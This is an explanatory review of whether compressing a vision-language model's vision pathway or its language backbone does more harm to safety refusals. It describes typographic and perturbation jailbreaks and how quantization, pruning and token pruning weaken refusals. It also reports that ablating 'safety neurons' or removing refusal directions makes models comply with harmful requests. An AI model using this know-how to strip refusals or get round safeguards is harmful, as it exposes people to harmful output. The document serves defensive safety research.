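# Does compressing the vision pathway or the language backbone do more harm to multimodal safety?

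## What are the parts of a vision-language model, and how is each compressed?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use them to answer questions about photographs, read documents and operate software. The models are large, so developers usually compress them before deployment by storing the model's numbers with fewer bits, setting some of those numbers to zero, or processing less of the image. Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests, and compression can weaken the refusals even when performance on ordinary tasks barely changes.

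A vision-language model has two very unequal parts. The vision pathway turns the image into vectors. The language backbone, a large language model, reads those vectors together with the user's words and writes the answer. Nobody has settled whether compressing the vision pathway or the backbone does more harm to safety. No published study appears to have compressed the image encoder and the backbone separately, under matched conditions, and run the same safety test on both versions. The evidence comes from experiments on one part or the other, which use different models, attacks and definitions of a safe answer.

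### From an image to an answer

LLaVA-1.5 is a good example because its design is simple. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as an open model trained only on public data. It is far behind today's best models, but safety researchers still use it. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses LLaVA-1.5 for its main comparison.

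Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a street to LLaVA-1.5 and asks what colour the bus is. The software resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The image encoder, a 24-layer vision transformer called CLIP that was trained earlier to match pictures with captions, represents each patch as a vector of 1,024 numbers. At every layer the patches exchange information, so the vector for a patch of red paint comes to include information about the bus around it. LLaVA-1.5 uses the vectors from the second-to-last layer, and Z denotes the full set of them.

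The backbone cannot use Z directly, because its own word vectors have a different length and a different meaning. A small module, the projector, does the conversion. In the first LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the projector was a single matrix:

H = W · Z

LLaVA-1.5 has two matrices with a simple nonlinear function (GELU) between them:

H = W₂ · GELU(W₁ · Z)

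In the set-up in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the first matrix expands each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the length of a word vector in the backbone, and the second matrix keeps it at that length. The result, H, is a row of 576 visual tokens, which the backbone processes much as it processes words. Some other models have a more elaborate bridge. In BLIP-2, for instance, a fixed set of learned "queries" collects information from the encoder's output, so the backbone receives the same small number of tokens whatever the image.

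The backbone of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 is Vicuna-7B, a language model with 32 layers and about seven billion weights. It receives the visual tokens and the question, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks one, appends it, and runs the backbone again. The probability of a whole answer x₁, x₂, … is the product of the steps:

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | H, question, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

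The model uses this loop to produce both answers, such as "The bus is red," and refusals, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that." It refuses when the words of a refusal are more probable than the words of an answer, and those probabilities depend partly on H.

### Which parts learned to refuse

Liu and Li's group trained the first LLaVA in two stages. First, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. Then they kept the encoder frozen and trained the projector and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of conversation, detailed description and reasoning about pictures. This data taught the model to be helpful about images and was not meant to teach it to decline requests. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a recent survey, describes the same template of a frozen encoder, a strong conversational language model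 and a shallow projector between them.

A vision-language model's tendency to refuse usually comes from its language model, which developers train on human preferences or example refusals, mostly in text and often before attaching an encoder. Researchers who add safety training to the combined model may still leave the vision components unchanged. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train LLaVA-type models to refuse, and kept the encoder and projector frozen.

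Compressing the vision encoder could also damage refusal, because the backbone learned its behaviour on the original encoder's visual tokens and a compressed encoder produces slightly different ones. Nor is the encoder always frozen during training. In the LLaVA-1.5 experiments of *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), the second stage updated the entire model.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization is the most common form of compression, and it works on any matrix in the encoder, projector or backbone. A weight normally takes 16 bits. Quantizing it to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values, so the software spaces 16 values evenly across the range of each group of weights and rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the values are 0.1 apart and no weight moves by more than 0.05. Seven billion weights shrink from about 14 gigabytes to about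 3.5, plus a little for storing the scale that sets the spacing in each group.

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, write the quantized matrix as the original plus a bounded error:

W_q = W + E, so that W_q · x = W · x + E · x

Quantization can change every weight slightly, and the largest possible change depends on the group's extreme values. Adding one weight of 6.7 to the group above would make the step 0.5 and allow errors of up to 0.25, which is larger than many of the weights themselves. Much of the skill in quantization lies in preventing such outliers from reducing the precision of the other weights in their group.

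### Removing weights with Wanda

Weight pruning sets a share of a model's weights to zero, traditionally the smallest ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* that this works badly on large language models because a few of the signals in them are around a hundred times larger than the rest, so even a tiny weight applied to one of those signals matters a great deal.

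Their method, Wanda, therefore scores each weight by its size times the size of what flows through it:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting input j to output i, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm of input j (the square root of its summed squares) over a small set of sample texts, 128 in the original experiments. In each output's row, the method sets the lowest-scoring share of weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, without retraining.

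In a simple example, one output has four weights, and a single sample token supplies the inputs 1, 2, 10 and 4. The target is 50 per cent sparsity, so two weights must be removed.

| Weight | Input | Wanda score | Removed by size alone? | Removed by Wanda? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | no | yes |
| −0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | no | no |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3.0 | yes | no |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | yes | yes |

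The full output is 0.9 − 1.0 + 3.0 + 0.4 = 3.3. Pruning by size reduces it to −0.1. Wanda removes the largest of the four weights but leaves an output of 2.0, much closer to the original. On the LLaMA model with seven billion weights, at 50 per cent sparsity, average accuracy over seven language tasks fell from 60.0 to 54.2 per cent with Wanda and to 46.9 per cent with pruning by size.

The scores depend on the sample data, so a weight that matters only for rare inputs, perhaps harmful requests, can be scored as unimportant. Comparing scores row by row clearly helped in language models, but Sun and colleagues found no such advantage in image classifiers. A method developed on language backbones may therefore not be the best one for a vision encoder, which complicates any comparison that uses it to prune both.

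Setting weights to zero does not by itself speed up a model on ordinary hardware, which still multiplies by the zeros. To gain speed, developers often impose a pattern that some NVIDIA chips can exploit, such as two zeros in every four neighbouring weights.

### Passing on less of the image

The 576 visual tokens usually outnumber the words of the question many times over, and much of a photograph is sky or pavement. Token pruning drops some of them and leaves the weights alone. Wang and colleagues give a general form: a function Φ scores each visual token vᵢ against some context C, and the model keeps the K tokens with the highest scores,

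V_keep = {vᵢ : Φ(vᵢ, C) ≥ γ_K}

where γ_K is the cut-off that leaves K tokens. At a pruning rate of 75 per cent, LLaVA-1.5 keeps 144 of its 576.

The methods differ in what they use as context. Vision-centric methods use only the image and keep the patches that receive most attention from other patches. Text-guided methods use the question, so "what colour is the bus?" would favour patches showing the bus. Query-based compression uses learned vectors, called queries, to combine information from all the patches into a few tokens. One such model, LLaVA-Mini, compresses the image by 99.8 per cent, to a single token. Unlike the other two approaches, query-based compression merges tokens instead of discarding them, and its queries need training. A difference in safety between a query-based model and ordinary LLaVA-1.5 could therefore come from that training as well as from the smaller number of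 tokens.

Early exit saves work one step sooner, inside the encoder. The layers of a vision transformer all produce vectors of the same shape, so the software can pass the output of layer 18, for example, to the projector and skip the remaining layers without causing an error. But the projector and the backbone were trained on output from the second-to-last layer, so the vectors they now receive fall outside their training distribution, as Bachu and colleagues point out. Early exit changes no weights in the parts that still run, so it isolates the effect of unfamiliar visual input fairly cleanly.

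### Shrinking the backbone's memory

The last method compresses what the backbone stores while it runs. For every token it has already processed, each layer keeps two vectors, a key and a value. When the backbone produces a new word, it compares a query vector with all the stored keys and takes a weighted mixture of the stored values:

attention = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the vectors. The store of keys and values is the key-value cache, and in long conversations it can take up more memory than anything else. Visual tokens sit in it too. In LLaVA-1.5, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, one image occupies roughly 300 megabytes at 16 bits and about 75 at 4 bits.

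Quantizing the cache rounds these vectors and leaves the weights at full precision. Outliers are a problem here too, and a more severe one. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, describe channels (positions in the vector) whose values spread over a far wider range than the others. If a whole layer shares one scale, those channels determine the rounding step, and values in the other channels are rounded to only a few distinct levels. Giving each channel its own scale avoids this, and using one scale for every 64 channels also helps, but less. Both take some extra memory. Their experiments used text-only models. In a vision-language model, the same rounding would affect the stored vectors for the image as well as the text, so cache quantization doesn't belong wholly to either the vision pathway or the backbone, although the memory it saves is the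 backbone's.

### Four kinds of harmful input

Whether a compressed model looks safe depends heavily on how the harm arrives.

The simplest test pairs a harmful written request with a harmless image, such as a picture of cars. The text contains everything the model needs to refuse. If refusals disappear after the encoder is compressed, the altered visual tokens must be the cause, because the text reaches the backbone unchanged. Merely adding an image has little effect on uncompressed models. In *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that varies one feature of an attack at a time, adding a blank, noisy or nature image raised the attack success rate by at most 2.2 percentage points.

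Pairing a harmful photograph with a neutral question reverses the arrangement. For example, the text might ask only what is leaning against a wall, while the picture shows a weapon there. The model can object only if danger recognised in an image triggers the refusals it learned from text. Elluru and colleagues include 150 such items in their 420-item benchmark, VLMSafe-420. They count a plain description of the harmful picture as compliance, which is strict, since many people would consider an accurate description of a weapon harmless or even useful. Under this rule, the uncompressed model properly refuses only 39 per cent of the benchmark, which leaves fewer refusals for compression to remove than one would expect.

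In a typographic attack, the harmful request or its key phrase appears as writing inside the image. The encoder has to read it, and the backbone has to recognise it as something to refuse. *FigStep* (2023) is a benchmark of harmful instructions rendered as images of text. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is broader, with 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Each question comes with three images (a generated picture, the key phrase as text, and the two combined), which makes 5,040 question-image pairs. Researchers were still using both benchmarks in 2026.

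A single average over all the MM-SafetyBench scenarios will understate any loss of refusals that compression causes on plainly harmful requests. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average attack success rate was 41 per cent when the questions were plain text and 72 per cent with the typographic images. Five of the scenarios cover politics and legal, financial or health advice, where a "safe" answer means declining to take a political position or adding a disclaimer. The plain-text rate in these already averaged 88 per cent, so a compressed model can hardly do worse. In the other eight, which cover plainly harmful things such as fraud and malware, the rate rose from 11 per cent with plain text to 55 per cent with the images.

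A model cannot follow a typographic attack if it cannot read the text in the image, so damage to the encoder may look like better safety. *MMJailBench* separates misreading from safety by giving the same instructions as typed text and as images of text. Across 16 models, the typed versions succeeded 50.7 per cent of the time and the image versions 40.6 per cent. Most of that gap remained after the researchers excluded inputs that the models misread. Putting the text in an image is therefore not always the stronger attack, although it appeared to be for LLaVA-1.5.

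An optimised perturbation is a pattern of small pixel changes that an attacker computes from the model's gradients to push the model towards a harmful answer. It tests whether the vision pathway is stable under changes chosen to exploit it. It is the hardest of the four to interpret after compression, because a pattern computed for the original weights may fail on the rounded ones while a new pattern computed for the compressed model might work well.

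### Counting what the model did

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. A judge, normally another language model, decides which answers are harmful. *MMJailBench* used GPT-5, which scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success. Bachu and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and also reported a toxicity score and the score from a reward model trained to prefer safe answers. Because judges and scoring differ, percentages from different papers are rarely comparable, and changes within one paper are more reliable.

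The attack success rate misleadingly counts nonsense as safe. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested uncompressed models, one of them, IDEFICS, scored well by giving irrelevant answers. They therefore added a refusal rate, the share of responses that begin by declining. For *MMJailBench*, Wang and colleagues instead used a conditional attack success rate, which excludes misread inputs and irrelevant answers from the total.

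Compression makes the problem worse, because a damaged model can start an apology and then become incoherent. Elluru and colleagues use a judge to assess whether each response refuses and whether it is coherent, and they count only coherent refusals as genuine. Their main text describes the other two categories as incoherent output and coherent harmful answers. However, the protocol in their appendix classes incoherent refusals as failures and all non-refusals as compliance, even when they are incoherent. The genuine-refusal figures are the same under either definition, so they are the ones to rely on.

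Xu and colleagues look at individual requests before and after compression. Their conditional flip rate is

(requests refused before and complied with after) ÷ (requests refused before)

A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. Before compression, a model refuses six of ten harmful requests and complies with the other four.

| Requests | Before compression | After compression |
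|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | refuses | refuses |
| 3 | refuses | complies |
| 4–6 | refuses | starts an apology, then gibberish |
| 7–8 | complies | complies |
| 9–10 | complies | gibberish from the first word |

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 40% | 30% |
| Conditional attack success rate, gibberish excluded | 40% | 60% |
| Refusal rate, judged by the opening words | 60% | 50% |
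| Genuine refusal | 60% | 20% |
| Conditional flip rate | – | 17% |

Compression made the model safer by the measure in the first row but much more dangerous by the measure in the second, because three of the five answers that still make sense are harmful. Genuine refusals fell by two thirds, but the flip rate is only one in six because three of the lost refusals became incoherent output, which does not count as compliance.

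*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result outside the study of refusals. It uses a different flip rate, which measures how often a model abandons a correct medical judgment when the story around it changes. A 4-bit version of the language model Qwen3-32B had the lowest flip rate of any model on one test, 2.6 per cent. Its competence had collapsed, so it had few correct judgments left to abandon.

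## Where in the model is the decision to refuse made?

The decision to refuse seems to form mostly in the language backbone, in a small group of neurons that respond mainly to harmful words. Harmful pictures can also lead to refusals, but researchers disagree about whether the backbone has a similar group of neurons for pictures. If it doesn't, a compression method can't protect those refusals by sparing a few neurons.

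The most detailed evidence comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They searched the backbones of ten open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. They define a neuron as a single number that one component of one layer computes for a token. The component is part of either the attention block, where tokens exchange information, or the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A model has about a million of these neurons. They read the neurons' values, or activations, at the last input token, just before the answer begins.

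### How to find a safety neuron

The search starts with a behavioural probe. Li and colleagues collected 900 harmful and 900 harmless written requests, gave most of them to each model, and kept only the harmful requests that it refused and the harmless ones that it answered. A probe trained on the content of the requests might have found neurons that respond to the topic of weapons, say, whether or not the model refuses. For each component of each layer, a simple classifier then learned to tell refused from answered requests by their activations. The researchers also measured how far each neuron's average differed between the two groups:

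dₙ = (average when refusing − average when answering) ÷ pooled standard deviation

Each neuron's score was the magnitude of dₙ, with the sign of the classifier's weight on that neuron. The candidates were the neurons whose scores lay more than three standard deviations from their layer's average, which left 1,800 to 2,300 per model.

A neuron can be active during refusals without helping to cause them, so the researchers next used activation patching. For each of the 500 highest-ranked candidates, they replaced the neuron's activation on a harmful request with its average over harmless requests, leaving the rest of the input unchanged. They measured how much this lowered the probability that the answer would open with a refusal such as "I cannot", averaged over 250 harmful requests.

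Almost any change inside a network shifts its output a little. The researchers therefore patched 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool in the same way, and compared each candidate with them:

Zₙ = (average fall for neuron n − average fall for the controls) ÷ standard deviation of the controls

If patching a control neuron lowers the refusal probability by 0.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a candidate that lowers it by 1.1 points has a Z of 5, far outside the range typical of controls. The researchers also corrected for the number of tests, since some of 500 candidates would otherwise pass by chance.

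When one neuron stops working, others that were nearly inactive can take over its job, which researchers call self-repair. In the last step, Li and colleagues looked for these backups. They fixed all the confirmed neurons at their average activations on harmless inputs, then repeated the probe and the patching on the altered model, for three rounds in total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38 to 78 per cent of the eventual total.

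Each model had between 48 and 130 text safety neurons. The average was 88, or about 0.01 per cent of all neurons. Most are in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers. Larger models did not have more of them. Qwen3-VL-8B had 92 and Qwen3-VL-32B had 73.

To run the same search for images, the researchers built ViSafe-Detect, a dataset of 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless images. Every image comes with the same neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown, so any difference in the model's behaviour must come from the image.

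This search found between zero and nine neurons per model, although it covered one more type of component than the text search. It found none in Gemma-4-31B, even though that model refused more than 90 per cent of the harmful pictures by a keyword count. It also found none in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, but that model refused only 5.7 per cent of the pictures, so there was little refusal behaviour to trace.

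### Refusal follows the words

A second benchmark, ViSafe-Eval, tests what makes the models refuse. It combines each of 472 harmful requests with eight image conditions and three kinds of query, for about 11,300 test items per model. The image can be absent, blank, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, or the harmful request rendered as print, handwriting or a poster. The query is the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or the neutral request for steps.

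The table gives refusal rates in per cent for five of the ten models. "Rendered" means the request in print inside the image.

| Model | Harmful query, no image | Harmful query, harmful picture | Harmless query, harmful picture | Neutral query, harmful picture | Neutral query, rendered request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 18.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 25.4 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
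| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 5.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 17.4 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

When the query is harmful, the image usually has little effect on whether the model refuses. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is an exception. A harmful image lowers its refusal rate by 14 points, and in about half of the cases where it switches to complying, it refers to the image first. When the query is harmless, a harmful image seldom leads to refusal.

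The last two columns are the most informative because the typed words are identical and harmless in both. InternVL3.5-8B refuses 57.8 per cent of harmful pictures but 89.2 per cent of harmful requests rendered as readable text in an image. All ten models refuse the rendered requests more often. Both kinds of harm arrive through the vision pathway, so the pathway alone cannot explain the difference.

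Some of that gap may arise simply because a rendered request states exactly what the user wants, while a picture of someone at a computer only hints at fraud. Li and colleagues also kept a request only if at least eight of the ten models refused it as plain text, so the benchmark favours harms that models already recognise in writing. Nine of the ten models still refused more than half of the harmful pictures under the neutral query.

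### Switching the neurons off

The researchers tested the combined effect of the text safety neurons by ablating them all at once, fixing each at its average value on harmless inputs. Refusal of harmful written requests fell by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out examples and by 2 to 21 points on requests from a different dataset. General ability barely changed. In the seven models tested on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy moved by at most 0.3 points.

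On ViSafe-Eval, ablating the text neurons lowered the refusal rate on directly harmful queries by 43 points on average. The drop ranged from 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL-2B. Ablating the visual neurons changed the average by about one point.

Ablating the text neurons also lowered refusal by 20 points on average when the query was neutral and only the picture was harmful. The researchers had found these neurons without using any images, so refusals of harmful pictures must depend partly on the same neurons as refusals of harmful words. Ablating the visual neurons had no consistent effect in this setting. Refusal fell by 6.9 points in one model and rose by 24 in another.

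Ablating the visual neurons lowered refusal by 2.8 to 40 points on pictures like those used to find them. The 40-point drop, in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, came from ablating a single neuron. The effect mostly disappeared on new pictures. Li and colleagues suspect that these neurons respond to visual features that recur in ViSafe-Detect, where one source supplied more than 80 per cent of the harmful images.

The comparison is also between about a hundred text neurons and fewer than ten visual ones. If thousands of neurons each contributed slightly to refusing harmful pictures, a search that tests them one at a time would miss nearly all of them. The result is good evidence against a small group of visual neurons controlling refusal, but, as the researchers point out, it doesn't rule out a visual mechanism spread across many neurons.

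Some of the text neurons may control the wording of a refusal more than the decision. The researchers measured how much ablation reduced refusals, which GPT-4o judged from the whole answer, and how much it reduced stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". In Qwen3.5-9B, the fall in refusals was only 0.09 times the fall in stock phrases, so the model mostly kept refusing but with different wording. In eight of the ten models the ratio was between 0.37 and 1.88, which suggests that ablation changed many of the decisions too.

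### Five directions against fifty

A backbone can also represent something without giving it a neuron of its own. Each layer passes on a vector of several thousand numbers, and a concept can correspond to a direction in that space, which is a particular weighted combination of the numbers. Li and colleagues computed the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs and removed the first k of them from the vector h:

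h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · vᵢ) vᵢ

Here v₁ to v_k are the directions, and the subtraction leaves h with no component along any of them. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, in percentage points and measured by keyword count, next to the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

| Directions removed | Text | Random, text | Visual | Random, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
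| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The text effect almost stops growing after five directions, while the visual effect keeps growing until fifty. The researchers conclude that text safety occupies about five directions and visual safety at least fifty. The same pattern appeared in three other Qwen models, where increasing the number of directions from five to fifty raised the visual effect by 9 to 35 points.

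These numbers are weaker evidence than the neuron counts. Removing five text directions lowered refusal by only 5 points, whereas ablating the same model's text neurons lowered it by 21 points on held-out requests, so the five directions capture only a small part of text safety. The first visual direction alone accounts for 30 of the 53 points. Removing more random directions also does more damage, and after subtracting that damage, the visual effect grows only from 22 points at five directions to 28 at fifty.

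### Image safety neurons in SafeNexus

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, found what looks like the opposite in models that take audio as well as images and text. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, masking the neurons they associated with image safety raised the attack success rate from 29.7 to 59.1 per cent, while masking an equal number of random neurons raised it only to 33.6 per cent. In VITA-1.5, masking the image-safety neurons raised the rate from 33.7 to 51.4 per cent, while masking random neurons lowered it slightly to 32.8 per cent.

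One reason for the disagreement is that the two groups mean different things by a safety neuron. Yu and colleagues looked only at the feed-forward blocks, and scored each neuron by its average activation and the weights that carry its output onwards:

Sₙ = ‖ average activation of n × output weights of n ‖

They selected the 3 per cent of neurons in each layer that were most active on harmful inputs, then excluded any that were also in the top 3 per cent for harmless inputs. This test measured only activity, whereas Li and colleagues required each neuron to lower the probability of refusal on its own. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025), a method for repairing pruned models, uses the term even more loosely, identifying "safety-critical neurons" by scoring individual weights.

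The sets also differ greatly in size. The backbone of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has 28 layers with 18,944 feed-forward neurons each, so 3 per cent is about 16,000 neurons before the subtraction. Both findings can be true, because masking thousands of neurons could disable a mechanism spread across many of them, which testing one neuron at a time would miss.

The third difference is that both the test and the search for the neurons involved text. The test behind the 59.1 per cent figure mixed 500 items in which the picture carries most of the harm with 500 in which the words do, so some of the increase probably comes from written harm. In the search, Yu and colleagues put a written instruction before every harmful request, stating that it was harmful and telling the model to refuse, but added nothing to the harmless requests. They reasonably wanted to activate safety mechanisms that a jailbreak might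 otherwise suppress, but some of their "image" neurons may be responding to the instruction.

They also found that the neurons involved in image safety overlap heavily with those for text and audio. When they masked only the neurons that appeared in all three sets, the attack success rate still rose to 52.1 per cent, so masking these shared neurons is enough to produce most of the effect. This fits the earlier finding that text neurons help to refuse harmful pictures.

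### Does the multilingual study settle it?

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same selection method on Qwen3-VL-8B but reported the two kinds of harm separately. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over ten languages.

| Main source of harm | No masking | Random neurons masked | Safety neurons masked |
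|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 30.7 | 26.1 | 51.2 |
| Words | 19.6 | 20.7 | 58.4 |

Masking a large set of neurons clearly weakens refusal even when the picture carries most of the harm, so the mixture of test items can't explain the whole SafeNexus result. That point favours SafeNexus, but the effect is almost twice as large for written harm (39 points against 21), which favours Li and colleagues. Within each language, 70 to 80 per cent of the safety neurons were the same for pictures and words. Safety training restricted to the neurons identified from text also lowered attack success on picture-based harm, by 45 per cent on average.

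The study shares several researchers with SafeNexus, uses an almost identical method, and also adds a written instruction to refuse, so it is not an independent check. The two can still be compared on one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which Li and colleagues also tested. Ablating the 3 visual neurons they found raised refusal of harmful pictures by 7 points, while ablating the 92 text neurons lowered it by 14.5 points. The simplest reading of all three studies is that the backbone has one refusal mechanism, which it acquired mostly from text and which harmful pictures activate less reliably.

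A refusal direction computed from text alone carries over to images. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed this direction by subtracting the average activation on answered text requests from the average on refused ones. They then strengthened each image input's component along that direction in three models. At most layers, the models came to refuse harmful pictures more often than harmless ones.

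The refusal direction carries over imperfectly to images, because all images share a large visual component that points towards refusal. At one layer of Gemma3 4B, the intervention made the model refuse 96.4 per cent of harmless images. When D'Incà and colleagues estimated the shared component from plain images in random colours and subtracted it, harmful and harmless images separated much better. The backbone's activations therefore contain a usable signal of visual harm, but the shared component obscures it.

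### What a search of the backbone leaves out

All three neuron studies examined only the backbone. They show which of its neurons matter for refusal, but they do not compare the backbone with the image encoder or the projector. Li and colleagues list both among the parts they did not examine. None of the three studies tested whole attention heads, which may also be critical for safety.

The rendered requests show why the encoder matters. InternVL3.5-8B refuses 89.2 per cent of them under a neutral query, where the only evidence of harm is in the visual tokens. An encoder that blurred the letters would remove that evidence, and with it the basis for refusing, even if every safety neuron in the backbone still worked.

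Direct changes to an encoder can also alter refusals. In *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026) intervened in the early encoder layers of one small model, along a direction that separates unsafe from safe images. Depending on the strength and sign of the change, the refusal rate for unsafe images went from 84 per cent to as low as 6 or as high as 96. The rate for safe images moved with it, from 32 per cent to 8 or 88, so the intervention made the model more or less willing to answer in general. The projector may matter too. When Elluru and colleagues patched the vision pathway of LLaVA-1.5, the projector had the most influence on the answers. However, the questions were about colour and size, so the result is not direct evidence about refusal.

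### Why ordinary compression may spare the critical neurons

Even if refusal depends on about 88 neurons out of a million, compression may harm it less than ablation does. Ablation finds the neurons that matter and fixes the values of all of them at once, including the backups, while compression changes the whole network without targeting them. The random-masking controls suggest that untargeted damage is much less harmful. In the multilingual study, masking random neurons raised attack success on written harm by about one point, while masking the safety neurons raised it by 39.

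Quantization leaves every neuron in place and changes its activation slightly. Suppose 88 neurons each push the model towards refusal by one unit, and rounding changes each push by about 5 per cent, up or down at random. Independent errors largely cancel, so the typical total error is √88 × 0.05, or about 0.5 units out of 88. Ablating the neurons would remove all 88 units. This estimate no longer holds if the errors all point the same way, or if an outlier makes the rounding very coarse.

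Pruning half of the weights with Wanda doesn't usually delete a neuron, since each neuron keeps half of its incoming weights. The greater danger is losing its outgoing weights. If a safety neuron barely activates on the sample texts, Wanda gives all of its outgoing weights low scores, and pruning could unintentionally disconnect it.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how compression affects refusal in two text-only Llama models. In every compressed version, a single direction still controlled refusal. Removing it made the model comply with many more harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Quantization left the direction at the same layer and token position, while pruning moved it in four of five cases.

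In Llama-2-7B, pruning with Wanda, using general instructions as sample texts, raised the attack success rate for plain harmful requests only from 16 to 17 per cent. Pruning by weight size alone raised it to 60 per cent, but that figure may include gibberish because any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. When Chhabra and Khalili added adversarial suffixes, strings of text designed to break refusals, pruning with Wanda raised attack success from 9 to 24 per cent. It rose only to 13 per cent when they used refused harmful requests as the sample texts instead, as one would expect if ordinary samples make safety-relevant weights look unimportant.

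## What do the image encoder and the projector contribute to safety?

Refusal depends on the vision pathway in two ways. The pathway has to detect any harm that appears only in the image, such as a weapon or a written instruction. It also has to give the backbone visual tokens that leave its refusal training working. Either can fail without the other. The second fails easily in LLaVA-1.5. In one test, the model refused nearly all of the typed requests when they came without an image, but complied with most of them when a blank image was added.

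### What a blank image does

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues tested three models on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless image that adds nothing essential. They either kept the image, covered it with noise, replaced it with a blank image or a caption, or removed it. The table shows the percentage of responses that another language model judged unsafe.

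| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Request and caption | 5.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Request and original image | 61.5 | 31.8 | 57.1 |
| Request and noisy image | 57.2 | 32.9 | 55.3 |
| Request and blank image | 56.9 | 38.5 | 52.4 |

A blank image contains nothing harmful, and the request is the same in every row, so the visual tokens themselves must be preventing refusals. The picture's content can't be the main cause, because a caption with much the same content adds less than four points. The effect was smaller on a second set, jailbreak prompts from the internet, where a blank image raised the 7B model's unsafe rate from 12.7 to 23.9 per cent.

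Newer models seem far less sensitive, judging by the small effect of harmless images in MMJailBench. This is likely due in part to a change in training. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) point out in *Seeing the Threat* that LLaVA-1.5 inherited its safety behaviour mainly from its language model, whereas the developers of newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL have begun to add safety training after joining the vision and language components. Results from LLaVA-1.5 may therefore overstate how fragile delivery is in current models.

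### How an image moves the backbone's state

Liu, Shang and colleagues plotted the backbone's internal state at the last input token and found that text-only inputs formed one cluster and inputs with an image, even a blank one, formed another. They attribute the lost refusals to this representation shift, because the backbone learned to refuse in the text-only region and an image moves its state to a region that this training didn't cover.

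Their method, CMRM, moves the state back while the model runs:

h_corrected = h_image + α · (h_text − h_blank)

h_image is the state with the real image, h_text is the state for the request alone, and h_blank is the state with a meaningless image. The bracketed term estimates the effect of including an image, whatever it shows, so adding the term should cancel that effect and keep the information in the picture. A strength of α = 1 worked well. With a separate correction for each request, the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe fell from 61.5 per cent to about 3 per cent. The correction changed no weights, so the backbone must still have been able to refuse.

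Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, argue that images shift a model's activations towards the region for harmless requests. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. Accuracy was about 90 per cent when a caption replaced the image, but about 65 per cent with the image. A classifier trained on the text versions labelled about 70 per cent of the harmful inputs that included images as safe.

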